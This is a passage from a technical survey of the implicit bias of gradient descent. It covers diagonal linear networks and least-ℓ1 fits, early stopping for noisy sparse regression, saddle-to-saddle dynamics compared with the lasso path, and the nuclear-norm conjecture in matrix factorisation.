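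How small α must be depends on the amount of data. In their simulations of sparse regression with noise, α had to be extremely small when the number of examples was close to the minimum at which the least-ℓ1 fit works. With slightly more examples, a much larger α was enough. The least-Euclidean-norm fit, which a large α gives, needs a number of examples proportional to the number of coefficients, whereas the least-ℓ1 fit needs a number proportional to the sparsity times log p.

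In *Compressive Sensing*, Chou and colleagues describe how to get the effect of a small start without starting small, by using weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of the weight vector separately. The final ℓ1 norm then satisfies the bound for a start ρ′ times smaller, where ρ′ depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. Their formula gives ρ′ ≈ 21 when the least-Euclidean-norm fit has length 1, the starting length is 0.5 and the learning-rate ratio is 0.1. Learning-rate ratios much below 0.1 cause numerical instability.

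### More than two weights per coefficient

With D weights per coefficient, theorists usually write βⱼ = aⱼ^D − bⱼ^D and start both aⱼ and bⱼ at the same small positive value. For D = 2 this equals the product uⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = (uⱼ + vⱼ)/2 and bⱼ = (uⱼ − vⱼ)/2. The subtraction lets βⱼ become negative, which a product of weights that start equal and positive can't do, as shown earlier for two weights.

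Woodworth and colleagues prove that the limits do not change with D. A very large start still gives the fit with the least Euclidean norm, and a vanishing start still gives the one with the least ℓ1 norm. An explicit penalty on the squared weights would instead favour a small Σⱼ|βⱼ|^(2/D), which rewards sparsity more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does when D is 3 or more. The informal argument from small weights therefore gives the wrong preference for deeper products.

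How quickly the ℓ1 preference takes hold does change. Matt and Stöger show that for D ≥ 3 and any ρ, the distance to a unique least-ℓ1 fit shrinks in proportion to a^D, where a is the starting size of the weights. The values of β₁ below are for the example β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, whose least-ℓ1 fit has β₁ = 0.

| a^D at the start | β₁ with D = 2 | β₁ with D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.023 |
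| 0.00005 | 0.0071 | 0.0003 |

The rows match α = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 above. In the last row, the D = 3 version is closer to the ℓ1 limit than the D = 2 version, even though its weights start larger, at 0.037 rather than 0.007. The difference is clearer in Matt and Stöger's simulations with noisy data. The noise pushed ρ close to 1, so two factors approached the least-ℓ1 fit very slowly, and three or more did better.

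It is less clear whether depth saves time. Chou and colleagues' survey gives an explicit bound on the excess ℓ1 norm for products of positive weights that all start at α. The table applies this bound to 1,000 coefficients with a minimum ℓ1 norm of 1. It also shows the time a coefficient needs to grow from the saddle when the slope of the original loss is −1.

| Guaranteed excess | α, two weights | Escape time | α, three weights | Escape time |
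|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 × 10^−17 | 38 | 0.0069 | 144 |
| 1% | 3 × 10^−152 | 349 | 0.00074 | 1,359 |

With three weights, gradient descent can start at an ordinary size, but each escape takes about four times as long. These are guarantees, and a typical dataset may need far less.

Depth also determines which exact fit is reached when several tie for the least ℓ1 norm. Wind and colleagues show that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient flow with D = 2 reaches the tied fit with the largest entropy, −Σⱼ|βⱼ| log|βⱼ|. With D > 2 it reaches the one with the largest Σⱼ|βⱼ|^(2/D), a quantity that an explicit penalty on the weights would make small. Both rules favour spread-out coefficients. For the input (1, 1) and output 1, all pairs of non-negative coefficients that sum to 1 are tied, and training ends at (½, ½) for every depth, although (1, 0) and (0, 1) are sparser.

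### Uneven starts and other parameterisations

All of this assumes that every coefficient starts at the same scale. Woodworth and colleagues show that fixed ratios between the starting scales stop mattering as α shrinks. Ratios that grow as α shrinks still affect which fit is reached. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows that if coefficient j starts at scale α^(1+hⱼ), the limit minimises the weighted sum Σⱼ(1 + hⱼ)|βⱼ|, so it can be far from the least-ℓ1 fit however small the starting weights are.

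In the example with input (1, 2), if the weights of β₁ start at scale 0.01 and those of β₂ at scale 10^−6, the coefficients in the weighted sum are 1 and 3. The sum is then 2 at (2, 0) and 3 at (0, 1), and training ends at about (1.998, 0.0008), close to the other sparse fit, (2, 0). *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) likewise finds that deep and general two-layer diagonal networks minimise a modified ℓ1 norm as the scale of the starting weights goes to zero.

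Other changes of variables produce other preferences. In *How to induce regularization in linear models* (2023), Chou, Maly and Stöger write βⱼ as sign(wⱼ)|wⱼ|^(2/q), with q between 1 and 2. They prove that gradient flow from a small start then nearly minimises Σⱼ|βⱼ|^q, provided no weight pauses at zero along the path. For q = 1.5 the example ends near (0.222, 0.889), between the fits that the Euclidean and ℓ1 norms select. The preference for sparse coefficients therefore comes from the parameterisation and the start, not from gradient descent alone.

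### Noisy data and early stopping

Real measurements contain noise, so suppose y = Xβ* + w, where w is random noise with standard deviation σ and β* has s non-zero coefficients. Every exact fit, including the least-ℓ1 one, reproduces the noise, so Zhao and colleagues stop training before it reaches one. This works because, from a small start, the large coefficients grow first and the path passes close to β* before it begins to fit the noise.

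Their theorem has three main conditions. One concerns the inputs. X must satisfy the restricted isometry property, which says that for every vector z with at most s + 1 non-zero entries,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Xz‖²/n ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The theorem requires small groups of inputs to be nearly uncorrelated, with δ at most of order 1/(κ√s log(p/α)), where κ is the ratio of the largest true coefficient to the smallest strong one. The starting size α must also be small, at most of order 1/p. Every non-zero coefficient must be either strong, with size at least 2σ log p·√(log p/n), or weak, with size at most 2σ√(log p/n).

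Under these conditions, with high probability, the estimate is accurate at every step between about log(p/α)/(ηm) and 1/(ητ). Here m is the size of the smallest strong coefficient and τ is the larger of δα and σ√(log p/n). With s₁ strong and s₂ weak coefficients, the distance from βₜ to β* is then at most of order

σ√(s₁/n) + σ√(s₂ log p/n),

plus a term of order α. During the growth stage described earlier, the weights of all but the strong coefficients stay of order 1/p. After it, the squared error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηm at each step until only the error due to noise is left.

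The usual error bound for the lasso is σ√(s log p/n), because its penalty shrinks large coefficients along with small ones. If every coefficient is strong, early-stopped gradient descent avoids the factor √(log p), which is about 2.8 for p = 2,000. Refitting the coefficients that the lasso selects can also remove its bias, but only if it selects the right ones.

The condition on X requires more examples than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They say that independent inputs satisfy it when n is much larger than s log p, but *More is Less* notes that a δ of order 1/√s requires at least on the order of s² log(p/s) examples. Earlier guarantees for gradient descent, including one by Li and colleagues from 2021, also needed the number of examples to grow like s². For noiseless data and gradient flow with two or more factors, Chou and colleagues reduce this to s log(p/s), which is the best possible.

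In practice nobody knows m or τ, so the stopping time has to be chosen using the data. Zhao and colleagues recommend setting some examples aside and stopping when the error on them starts to rise, or choosing the time by cross-validation. In 50 trials, cross-validation was more reliable than a formula that estimates the prediction error from the noise level. With 200 examples, 500 coefficients and α = 10^−5, the timing did not need to be precise, because the estimate stayed accurate from about step 200 to step 1,000. Its ℓ1 norm stayed close to the true value of 8 during those steps.

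### What the simulations show

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with the lasso and with SCAD and MCP, two penalties designed to shrink large coefficients less than the lasso does. Each dataset had 200 training examples, four non-zero coefficients (−1, 2, 2 and 3) and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.64. The table shows four of their eight settings. Each entry is the median over 50 runs of the squared error in the coefficients, divided by the squared size of β* and multiplied by 1,000.

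| Coefficients p | Correlation of neighbouring inputs | Gradient descent | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.520 | 3.11 | 0.613 | 0.628 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.568 | 4.51 | 0.691 | 0.733 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.385 | 4.62 | 0.519 | 0.484 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.460 | 6.98 | 0.646 | 0.708 |

Across all eight settings, the lasso's squared error was 6 to 15 times that of gradient descent. Gradient descent's advantage over SCAD and MCP was much smaller. In two settings, SCAD or MCP had a slightly lower prediction error than gradient descent, although the paper says gradient descent performed best throughout. All the prediction errors were close to the noise level, so no method could predict much better than the others.

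These experiments also go beyond the theorem. For p = 500, its thresholds class coefficients as strong above about 1.39 in magnitude and weak below 0.22, so the true coefficient of −1 is neither. The good results here suggest that the method doesn't need the gap between strong and weak coefficients that the proof requires.

The same appears to be true of the restricted isometry property. In noiseless tests with 200 examples and up to 10,000 coefficients, four of them non-zero, Zhao and colleagues gave every pair of inputs a correlation of 0.5, which violates the property. Gradient descent still recovered β* as α shrank, but it needed a smaller step size and converged more slowly.

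However, the least-ℓ1 fit recovers every target with at most s non-zero coefficients only if X has the null space property. This property requires that, for every non-zero z with Xz = 0, the absolute values of any s entries add up to less than those of the rest. Zhao and colleagues test a case where the property fails even for s = 1. It has two examples, with inputs (0.2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0, −1) and output 1 for both. The data come from β* = (5, 0, 0), the sparsest exact fit, but (0, 1, −1) also fits and has an ℓ1 norm of 2 instead of 5.

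As α shrank, the solution gradient descent reached approached (0, 1, −1). The first coefficient, whose true value is 5, came out as 0.30 with α = 1, 0.029 with α = 0.1 and 0.0000006 with α = 10^−5.

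## The order in which saddles are visited on the way to a fit

When the starting weights are very small, the training loss stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and flattens out again at a lower level, repeating this pattern several times. Pesme and Flammarion plot such a run with five training examples and seven coefficients, started at α = 10^−120. On each flat stretch, the run is close to a saddle, where some coefficients are zero and the others fit the data as well as they can. At each drop, it moves quickly to the next saddle. This behaviour is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. For the product parameterisation β = u∘v, an algorithm can compute every saddle on the path and the time of every jump from the data alone.

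### Measuring time in units of log(1/α)

At any fixed time, the coefficients tend to zero as α shrinks, because the run starts closer to the saddle at the origin. To get a useful limit, Pesme and Flammarion measure time in units of log(1/α), which is how long an escape takes. A jump between saddles takes roughly the same ordinary time whatever α is, so its duration in the new units tends to zero.

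The exact solution βⱼ = α² sinh(−2Gⱼ) from the previous section, where Gⱼ is the accumulated slope along βⱼ, shows what happens between jumps. Let sⱼ = −Gⱼ/log(1/α), the accumulated negative slope in rescaled time. Unless sⱼ is close to zero, the size of βⱼ is about ½α^(2−2|sⱼ|). For α = 10^−10 this gives 0.00005 at sⱼ = 0.8, 0.5 at sⱼ = 1 and 50 at sⱼ = 1.1, so every ordinary size of coefficient corresponds to an |sⱼ| very close to 1. In the limit, three rules hold:

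- Every sⱼ stays between −1 and 1, because the coefficients stay bounded.
- If sⱼ is strictly between −1 and 1, then βⱼ = 0.
- βⱼ can be positive only while sⱼ = 1, and negative only while sⱼ = −1.

While the run stays at a saddle, the slopes gⱼ are constant, so each sⱼ changes at rate −gⱼ. When one of the sⱼ is about to leave the allowed range, the run has to jump away from the saddle.

### A path with two coefficients

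Pesme and Flammarion's two-coefficient example, whose saddles appeared earlier, has the target β* = (−0.2, 2). The loss here is ½(β − β*)ᵀM(β − β*), where M has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). It omits the earlier factor 1/n, so the losses below are twice the earlier ones and the times are half those in the paper.

| Rescaled time | Coefficients | Loss | Negative slopes | s at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
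| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | 0.14 | (0.2, 0.16) | (1, 0.8) |
| 5 to 6.67 | (0.2, 0) | 0.12 | (0, 0.12) | (1, 1) |
| 6.67 to 23.33 | (0, 1.6) | 0.012 | (−0.12, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| from 23.33 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

At the origin, s₁ grows faster than s₂ and reaches 1 at time 5. The first coefficient then switches on and settles at 0.2, its best value while the second is zero. The second coefficient's accumulated slope, s₂, is still 0.2 short of 1 and now grows at a rate of 0.12, so the second coefficient switches on 1.67 time units later.

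Both coefficients are now free, but the run cannot go straight to the target, because s is (1, 1), which allows only non-negative coefficients, and the target's first coefficient is −0.2. The best non-negative fit is (0, 1.6), so the first coefficient switches off. It can become negative only after s₁ has fallen from 1 to −1, which takes 2/0.12 = 16.67 units of time. Halfway through this fall, at time 15, s₁ is zero and the coefficient's two weights are back at exactly their starting values. The first coefficient therefore switches on, off, and on again with the opposite sign.

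The steps are distinct only if α is tiny. On the first jump, β₁ takes about 11 units of ordinary time to climb from 0.02 to 0.18, which is 10% to 90% of its value at the next saddle, (0.2, 0). The wait at that saddle lasts 1.67 × log(1/α). For α = 0.01 this is only 7.7 units, so the first two steps overlap. The wait is 38 units for α = 10^−10 and 460 for α = 10^−120.

### The general algorithm

The same reasoning works for any number of coefficients. Start with β = 0 and s = 0, and repeat these steps until every slope is zero:

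1. Compute the slopes g at the current β.
2. Find the shortest time Δ after which some sⱼ, changing at the rate −gⱼ, would leave the range from −1 to 1.
3. Add Δ to the clock and subtract Δg from s.
4. Replace β by the best fit whose coefficients are non-negative where sⱼ = 1, non-positive where sⱼ = −1 and zero everywhere else.

Pesme and Flammarion prove that as α goes to zero, gradient flow in rescaled time converges to the path this algorithm produces, uniformly on every bounded closed interval that contains no jump time. The theorem applies whether there are more coefficients than examples or fewer, and its condition on the inputs holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the match worsened after each saddle. After submitting the paper, they learned that researchers in compressed sensing had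 already published the algorithm, called the adaptive inverse scale space method, to compute least-ℓ1 fits.

A simpler rule would be to leave each saddle in the direction of steepest downward curvature. The downward curvature for an inactive coefficient is −|gⱼ|, so this rule switches on the coefficient with the largest slope and refits. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this is orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that need not end at the least-ℓ1 fit. The rule ignores the slope that each coefficient has accumulated at earlier saddles.

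A dataset from *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* separates the two rules. It has two training examples, with inputs (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) and outputs 1 and 0. With the loss ½‖Xβ − y‖², the first coefficient switches on at time 1 and settles at 0.8. The other three then have the following slopes and waiting times:

| Coefficient | s at time 1 | Negative slope | Further time needed |
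|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.28 | 3.57 |

The greedy rule picks coefficient 2, which has the steepest slope, and ends at the exact fit (1.33, −0.67, 0, 0), whose ℓ1 norm is 2. Gradient flow from a tiny start switches on coefficient 3 instead, because coefficient 2 can't become negative until the positive slope it accumulated at the origin is cancelled, while coefficient 3's accumulated slope was already most of the way to 1. The flow then moves to (0, 0, 1.4, 0), switching coefficient 1 off, and at time 5.63 it jumps to (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, 1.63.

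### How many saddles a run visits

On well-behaved data, gradient descent visits few saddles. If the inputs are exactly uncorrelated and scaled so that XᵀX/n is the identity, a coefficient with target value βⱼ* switches on at time 1/|βⱼ*| and never switches off. A target of (3, 2, 1, 0, …) gives jumps at times 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Pesme and Flammarion prove that nearly the same happens under the restricted isometry property if the sizes of the non-zero coefficients are far enough apart. The number of jumps then equals the number of non-zero coefficients. With 20 coefficients, at least 20 examples and two non-zero target values, the earlier count gave 786,432 saddles for generic inputs, but a run on data that also meets these conditions visits only two of them.

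Correlated inputs can make the path longer. In the two-coefficient example, the path passes through all three saddles. In another of Pesme and Flammarion's runs, several coefficients switch on and off along the way, even though the target has only one non-zero coefficient out of six.

The loss falls at every jump, so a run never returns to a saddle and cannot make more jumps than there are saddles. Pesme and Flammarion call this bound "very crude" and leave open whether the number of jumps is exponential in the worst case.

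### The comparison with the Lasso path

The lasso is a natural place to look for an answer. As its penalty λ falls from a large value to zero, its solution follows a continuous path of straight segments from the origin to the least-ℓ1 fit. *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path* (Mairal and Yu, 2012) proves that with p variables the largest possible number of segments is exactly (3^p + 1)/2, which is 1,743,392,201 for p = 20. The construction adds one variable at a time, and each addition turns a path of k segments into one of 3k − 1. The old coefficients follow their previous path, retrace it to zero when the new variable enters, and then follow it again with all signs reversed.

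The time average β̄ of the coefficients during training is closely related to this path. For squared error, the average slope along a run equals the slope at β̄, so at rescaled time t the negative slopes at β̄ are s/t, and none exceeds 1/t in size. The lasso with penalty λ = 1/t requires this too, and also requires every non-zero coefficient to have a slope of exactly that size, with the right sign. The average meets this second requirement as long as no coefficient has switched off. A coefficient that has switched off still contributes to the average, but its sⱼ may no longer be 1 or −1.

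Berthier (2025) proves a version of this in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*. If each lasso coefficient divided by λ moves in only one direction as λ falls, then in the limit of small α the average minimises the lasso objective exactly at every time. Otherwise, the theorem bounds how far the objective exceeds its minimum in terms of how much the path reverses. Of 1,000 random problems with four coefficients and three examples, 76 per cent met the condition. In the runs Berthier plots, the excess stayed below 4 per cent of the minimum and was about ten times smaller when the condition held.

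The two-coefficient example does not satisfy the condition. Its average matches the lasso exactly until time 6.67, when the first coefficient drops to zero. At time 8.33 the lasso solution is (0, 0.40) and the average is (0.04, 0.32). The lasso objective at the average is still only about 0.4 per cent above the minimum. The lasso path has five segments, the most that two coefficients allow, so this problem is a worst case for the lasso as well as for the saddles.

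Mairal and Yu's result does not show that training can make exponentially many jumps. Under Berthier's condition, a lasso coefficient that leaves zero never returns, so the path has at most p + 1 segments. The exponentially long paths depend on coefficients that reverse, and only the approximate theorem applies to those. That theorem compares values of the objective, and two paths with similar values can have very different numbers of steps. Training makes at most 2^p jumps, which for p ≥ 2 is fewer than the (3^p + 1)/2 segments a lasso path can have. It is not known whether the worst-case number of jumps is exponential in p.

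In *The Well Tempered Lasso*, Li and Singer (2018) prove that a tiny amount of noise in the data reduces the number of segments in an exponentially long lasso path to a polynomial in the size of the problem. Saddle-to-saddle paths may well be short on real data for a similar reason, but the theorem covers only the lasso.

### Products of three or more weights

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* extends the theory to deeper products. Suppose βⱼ is a product of three weights that start at α times (a, b, c), with a and b positive and c the smallest in size. While the weights are small, the slope gⱼ is nearly constant, and the differences between their squares never change. This leaves one equation for the third weight, and solving it gives the time for βⱼ to grow to an ordinary positive size:

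time ≈ D⁺/(α|gⱼ|), where D⁺ = ∫ dx / (√(x² + a² − c²) √(x² + b² − c²)), with x running from c to infinity.

In the paper's interpretation, this is a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends only on the proportions of the starting weights, and the speed is the slope of the original loss. For a coefficient that becomes negative, the distance is instead D⁻, the same integral taken from minus infinity to c. If the weights start in the ratio √2 : √2 : 1, the distance is π/4 for positive growth and 3π/4 for negative growth, so under slopes of equal size a coefficient takes three times as long to become large and negative as to become large and positive.

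The only change to the algorithm is that each sⱼ now has its own limits, Dⱼ⁺ above and −Dⱼ⁻ below, in place of 1 and −1. As α goes to zero, the run passes arbitrarily close to each point the algorithm produces and ends at the exact fit that minimises the modified ℓ1 norm. This norm multiplies each positive coefficient by its Dⱼ⁺ and the size of each negative one by its Dⱼ⁻. The theorem assumes that an exact fit exists, that each coefficient has a single smallest starting weight and that no two coefficients tie to switch on next. It shows that the number of steps is finite but does not bound it.

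In the four-coefficient dataset, changing the starting weights can change which fit the run reaches. If the three weights of every coefficient start in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0, all the distances equal π/2, and the run ends at the ordinary least-ℓ1 fit, (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20). Doubling the starting weights of coefficient 1 halves its distances. It then switches on sooner, when coefficient 3 has accumulated less slope, and coefficient 4 switches on next. The run ends at (1, 0, 0, −0.71), which fits the same data using different inputs. Shrinking α further does not restore the least-ℓ1 fit, because all the times grow by the same factor. With two weights per coefficient, doubling the starting weights changes the escape time by only a constant, which is negligible next to log(1/α).

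The paper tests its theory on this dataset with a more complicated two-layer model, initialised at a scale of 10^−60 and trained in high-precision arithmetic. The plateaus matched the algorithm's predictions. The first coefficient changed sign without first shrinking back to its starting size of about 10^−120, which is impossible under gradient flow. The paper attributes this to the finite step size of 0.1. The experiment supports the two-layer part of the theorem but does not test products of three or more weights.

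### Linear networks with full weight matrices

In an ordinary linear network, each layer's weights form a full matrix, and the model multiplies the input by each matrix in turn. The rank of the matrices' product, which is the number of independent directions it can output, is the natural counterpart of the number of non-zero coefficients. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* conjectures that, as the scale of the random initial weights tends to zero, gradient flow visits saddles of increasing rank, fitting first like a network one neuron wide, then like one two neurons wide, and so on.

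The paper proves the first of these steps. If the gradient at the zero matrix has a single largest singular value, the run leaves the origin along the path of a network one neuron wide, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. This happens with probability one for networks of two or three layers. For deeper networks, the proof gives a probability of at least one half, because it cannot rule out that the network gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

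Two obstacles prevent a proof for the later steps. First, the random start ensures that the run leaves the origin in a typical direction, but it might approach the next saddle along one of the rare directions from which it cannot escape. Adding a little noise near each saddle would remove this problem. Second, with three or more layers, the later saddles differ in shape from the origin. At these saddles, the loss curves upwards in some directions, and the run has to escape along others where the curvature is zero.

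The experiments are consistent with the conjecture. A four-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer, trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, went through three plateaus. If the conjecture is right, full matrices behave more simply than diagonal ones, where the number of active coefficients can fall as well as rise.

Whether a network shows plateaus depends on how its starting weights scale with its width w. The paper proves that, if the starting weights are random with variance w^(−γ), a wide network with L layers starts close to a global minimum and far from every saddle when 1 − 1/L ≤ γ < 1, and close to a saddle when γ > 1. In tests at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, the plateaus disappeared as width increased in the first case and grew longer in the second.

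### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse because the ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss has no useful Hessian at the origin. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) instead relies on the fact that the part of the loss that drives training near the origin is homogeneous, meaning that doubling all the weights of an L-layer network multiplies that part by 2^L. The paper uses this to define escape directions, along which the weights grow in fixed proportions. Each direction has its own escape speed.

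In the fastest escape direction, the later layers are provably close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a fraction of order 1/√ℓ to the sum of squared singular values. The constants are large, however. The full bound is 8c/(√ℓ − c), where c depends on the data and the escape speed, and it falls below 1 only when ℓ > 81c². With c = 1, it gives no information about the first 81 layers.

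The early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with a three-layer network and eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with loss gradients that alternate in sign. The fastest direction with rank one in every layer has speed √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, while a direction with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. In their experiments, which kept the overall size of the weights fixed, the faster kind of direction was found more often in wider networks.

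There is no proof that gradient descent finds the fastest direction in general, and finding it is computationally hard in the worst case even for shallow networks. It is also unproven that the later layers stay close to rank one until the next saddle, or that training then visits a sequence of saddles. The evidence for those steps comes from experiments. A six-layer network trained on MNIST digits from small initial weights passed two distinct plateaus. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second became large towards the end of training. Six layers gave more distinct plateaus than four, which suggests that a ReLU network may need depth as well as small initial weights to show a clear series of plateaus.

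## Matrix factorisation and whether low norm or low rank is preferred

With the product parameterisation, gradient descent from a tiny initialisation reaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is often sparse. For matrices, low rank corresponds to sparsity, and the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) corresponds to the ℓ1 norm. An exact fit with the lowest rank may not have the smallest nuclear norm, and researchers have disagreed about which kind of fit gradient descent tends to reach.

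The usual test problem is matrix completion, filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the observed ones. In a table of film ratings, for example, each viewer has a row, each film has a column, and most entries are blank. Any values in the blanks fit the observed ratings, so completion needs a further assumption, usually that the matrix has low rank. Matrix sensing generalises this problem by letting each observation be a weighted sum of entries, ⟨A, X⟩ = Σ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ.

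One can fit a target matrix M by writing the model's matrix as X = UUᵀ and training U. The number of columns of U limits the rank of X, so a square U does not restrict it. X is always positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues), so its nuclear norm equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. This is also the sum of the squares of all the weights in U. Rectangular matrices can be represented as off-diagonal blocks of a larger UUᵀ.

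### Stationary points keep a subset of the eigenvectors

Suppose first that we observe every entry of M and use the loss

L(U) = ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The gradient is (UUᵀ − M)U. At a stationary point it is zero, so XU = MU, and multiplying on the right by Uᵀ gives X² = MX. Since X² is symmetric, MX must equal its transpose XM. Symmetric matrices that commute in this way share a set of eigenvectors. If a shared eigenvector has eigenvalue x in X and μ in M, the equation becomes x² = μx, so x is either 0 or μ.

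A stationary X therefore keeps some of M's eigenvectors, with their eigenvalues unchanged, and drops the rest. Every such choice is stationary, provided it keeps no more eigenvectors than U has columns. If M has d distinct positive eigenvalues and U is square, there are 2^d choices. Each choice gives a family of weight settings, because replacing U by UQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection, leaves UUᵀ unchanged.

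The eight families for d = 3 and eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 are listed below. The loss of each is a quarter of the sum of the squares of its missing eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalues kept | Rank | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.5 | local maximum |
| 1 | 1 | 3.25 | strict saddle |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | strict saddle |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | strict saddle |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 2.25 | strict saddle |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 | strict saddle |
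| 3 and 2 | 2 | 0.25 | strict saddle |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 | global minimum |

If U were diagonal, this would be the separable loss from earlier, with 27 isolated stationary points. Allowing full matrices joins those points into eight families. The exact fits form one family with two separate pieces, distinguished by the sign of U's determinant, and each of the other seven families is connected. *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2016) derives the stationary points from the loss's rotational symmetry. The zero matrix is stationary because every rotation leaves it fixed, and applying the same argument within smaller subspaces gives the rest.

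The incomplete fits are unstable because the loss has negative curvature in some direction at each of them. A square U with rank below d has a unit vector w with Uw = 0. Adding εvwᵀ to U, where v is a missing eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, changes UUᵀ by exactly ε²vvᵀ, and the curvature of the loss in this direction is −μ.

If U has only r columns, there are C(d, 0) + … + C(d, r) families, as for the linear autoencoder. *From Symmetry to Geometry* (2020) points out that every choice of eigenvectors except the r leading ones is then a saddle. With two columns in the example above, the point that keeps eigenvalues 3 and 2 becomes the global minimum. The point that keeps 3 and 1 remains a saddle, because rotating the eigenvector for 1 towards the one for 2 lowers the loss.

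The curvature argument also works when we observe only some entries. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) proves that if f is convex with continuous second derivatives and U is square, every stationary point of ½f(UUᵀ) is a global minimum or a strict saddle. So if training converges from a random start, it almost surely ends at a global minimum. With missing entries there may be many global minima, and the theorem does not show which one training reaches.

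### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The nuclear-norm conjecture mentioned earlier would imply a preference for low norm. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) consider gradient flow that starts at αX₀, where X₀ is any full-rank matrix. They conjectured that if the endpoints converge to an exact fit as α goes to zero, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite exact fits.

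They proved this when the measurement matrices commute and X₀ is the identity. The measurement matrices then share a set of eigenvectors, which X keeps throughout training. Only the eigenvalues of X change, and they follow the same equations as coefficients written as squares. The earlier ℓ1 result therefore applies to the eigenvalues, whose sum is the nuclear norm. If the measurement matrices do not commute, the eigenvectors of X can change during training, and the proof no longer works.

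The evidence for the general case came from experiments. In one, Gunasekar and colleagues took 300 random measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2. Gradient descent on a square U recovered the matrix well from a small initialisation, even though 300 measurements are too few to determine a general symmetric matrix of that size. With only 25 measurements, recovery was impossible, but gradient descent still tended to find fits with a low nuclear norm.

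They also searched small problems systematically. A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has six separate entries, so there are 15 ways to observe four of them. For each, they tried every combination of ten values between −1 and 1 for the observed entries, which gave 150,000 problems, and discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion. The solutions reached from small initialisations had the minimum nuclear norm to within numerical error. The counterexample that later refuted the conjecture uses a 4 × 4 matrix, a size the search did not cover.

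On real film ratings, the match was less exact. The MovieLens dataset has about 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Training the factors gave a nuclear norm 6 per cent above the minimum and a lower test error than the minimum-norm fit. Gunasekar and colleagues saw similar gaps in some simulations. They suggested that the starting weights were not small enough or that the numerical approximation was inaccurate, but acknowledged that the conjecture might need to be weakened.

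### Recovery under restricted isometry

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved that gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix under the restricted isometry property described earlier, with low-rank matrices in place of sparse vectors. The property now requires the average of ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² over the m measurements to lie within a factor of 1 ± δ of ‖X‖² for every X up to a certain rank. The target M is positive semidefinite with rank r and largest eigenvalue 1, and κ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The theorem requires the property up to rank 4r, with δ at most of order 1/(κ³√r log²d). On the order of dr² random Gaussian measurements are enough for this, up to logarithms and factors of κ, while a general d × d matrix has about d² unknowns.

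Training starts at U = αB, where B is any orthogonal matrix and α is at most of order 1/d, with a further limit that depends on δ. The step size η is at most of order δ. Then, at every step between about κ log(d/α)/η and 1/(η√(dκα)), the squared error ‖UUᵀ − M‖² is at most of order α√d/κ². A smaller α lowers this bound and lengthens the window. For d = 100, κ = 1 and α = 1/d⁵, the window runs from about 28/η to 10,000/η steps if we ignore constants, so we don't need to choose the stopping time precisely.

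The proof compares training with the fully observed problem. Each update multiplies U by I − ηG, where

G = (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ − M⟩ Aᵢ.

If we observed M in full, G would be UUᵀ − M, and gradient descent from a small initialisation would stay close to matrices of rank at most r. The restricted isometry property makes the actual G act almost like UUᵀ − M on such matrices, so gradient descent with the actual G also stays close to them. The factorisation is essential because it keeps the small eigenvalues from growing too quickly. In simulations, gradient descent on the matrix itself recovered M less well.

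The theorem does not cover matrix completion, because the property fails there. A matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank one, but all its measurements are zero. We also can't use the theorem to tell whether low norm or low rank is preferred, because under its conditions the target has both the lowest rank and the lowest nuclear norm of all exact fits.

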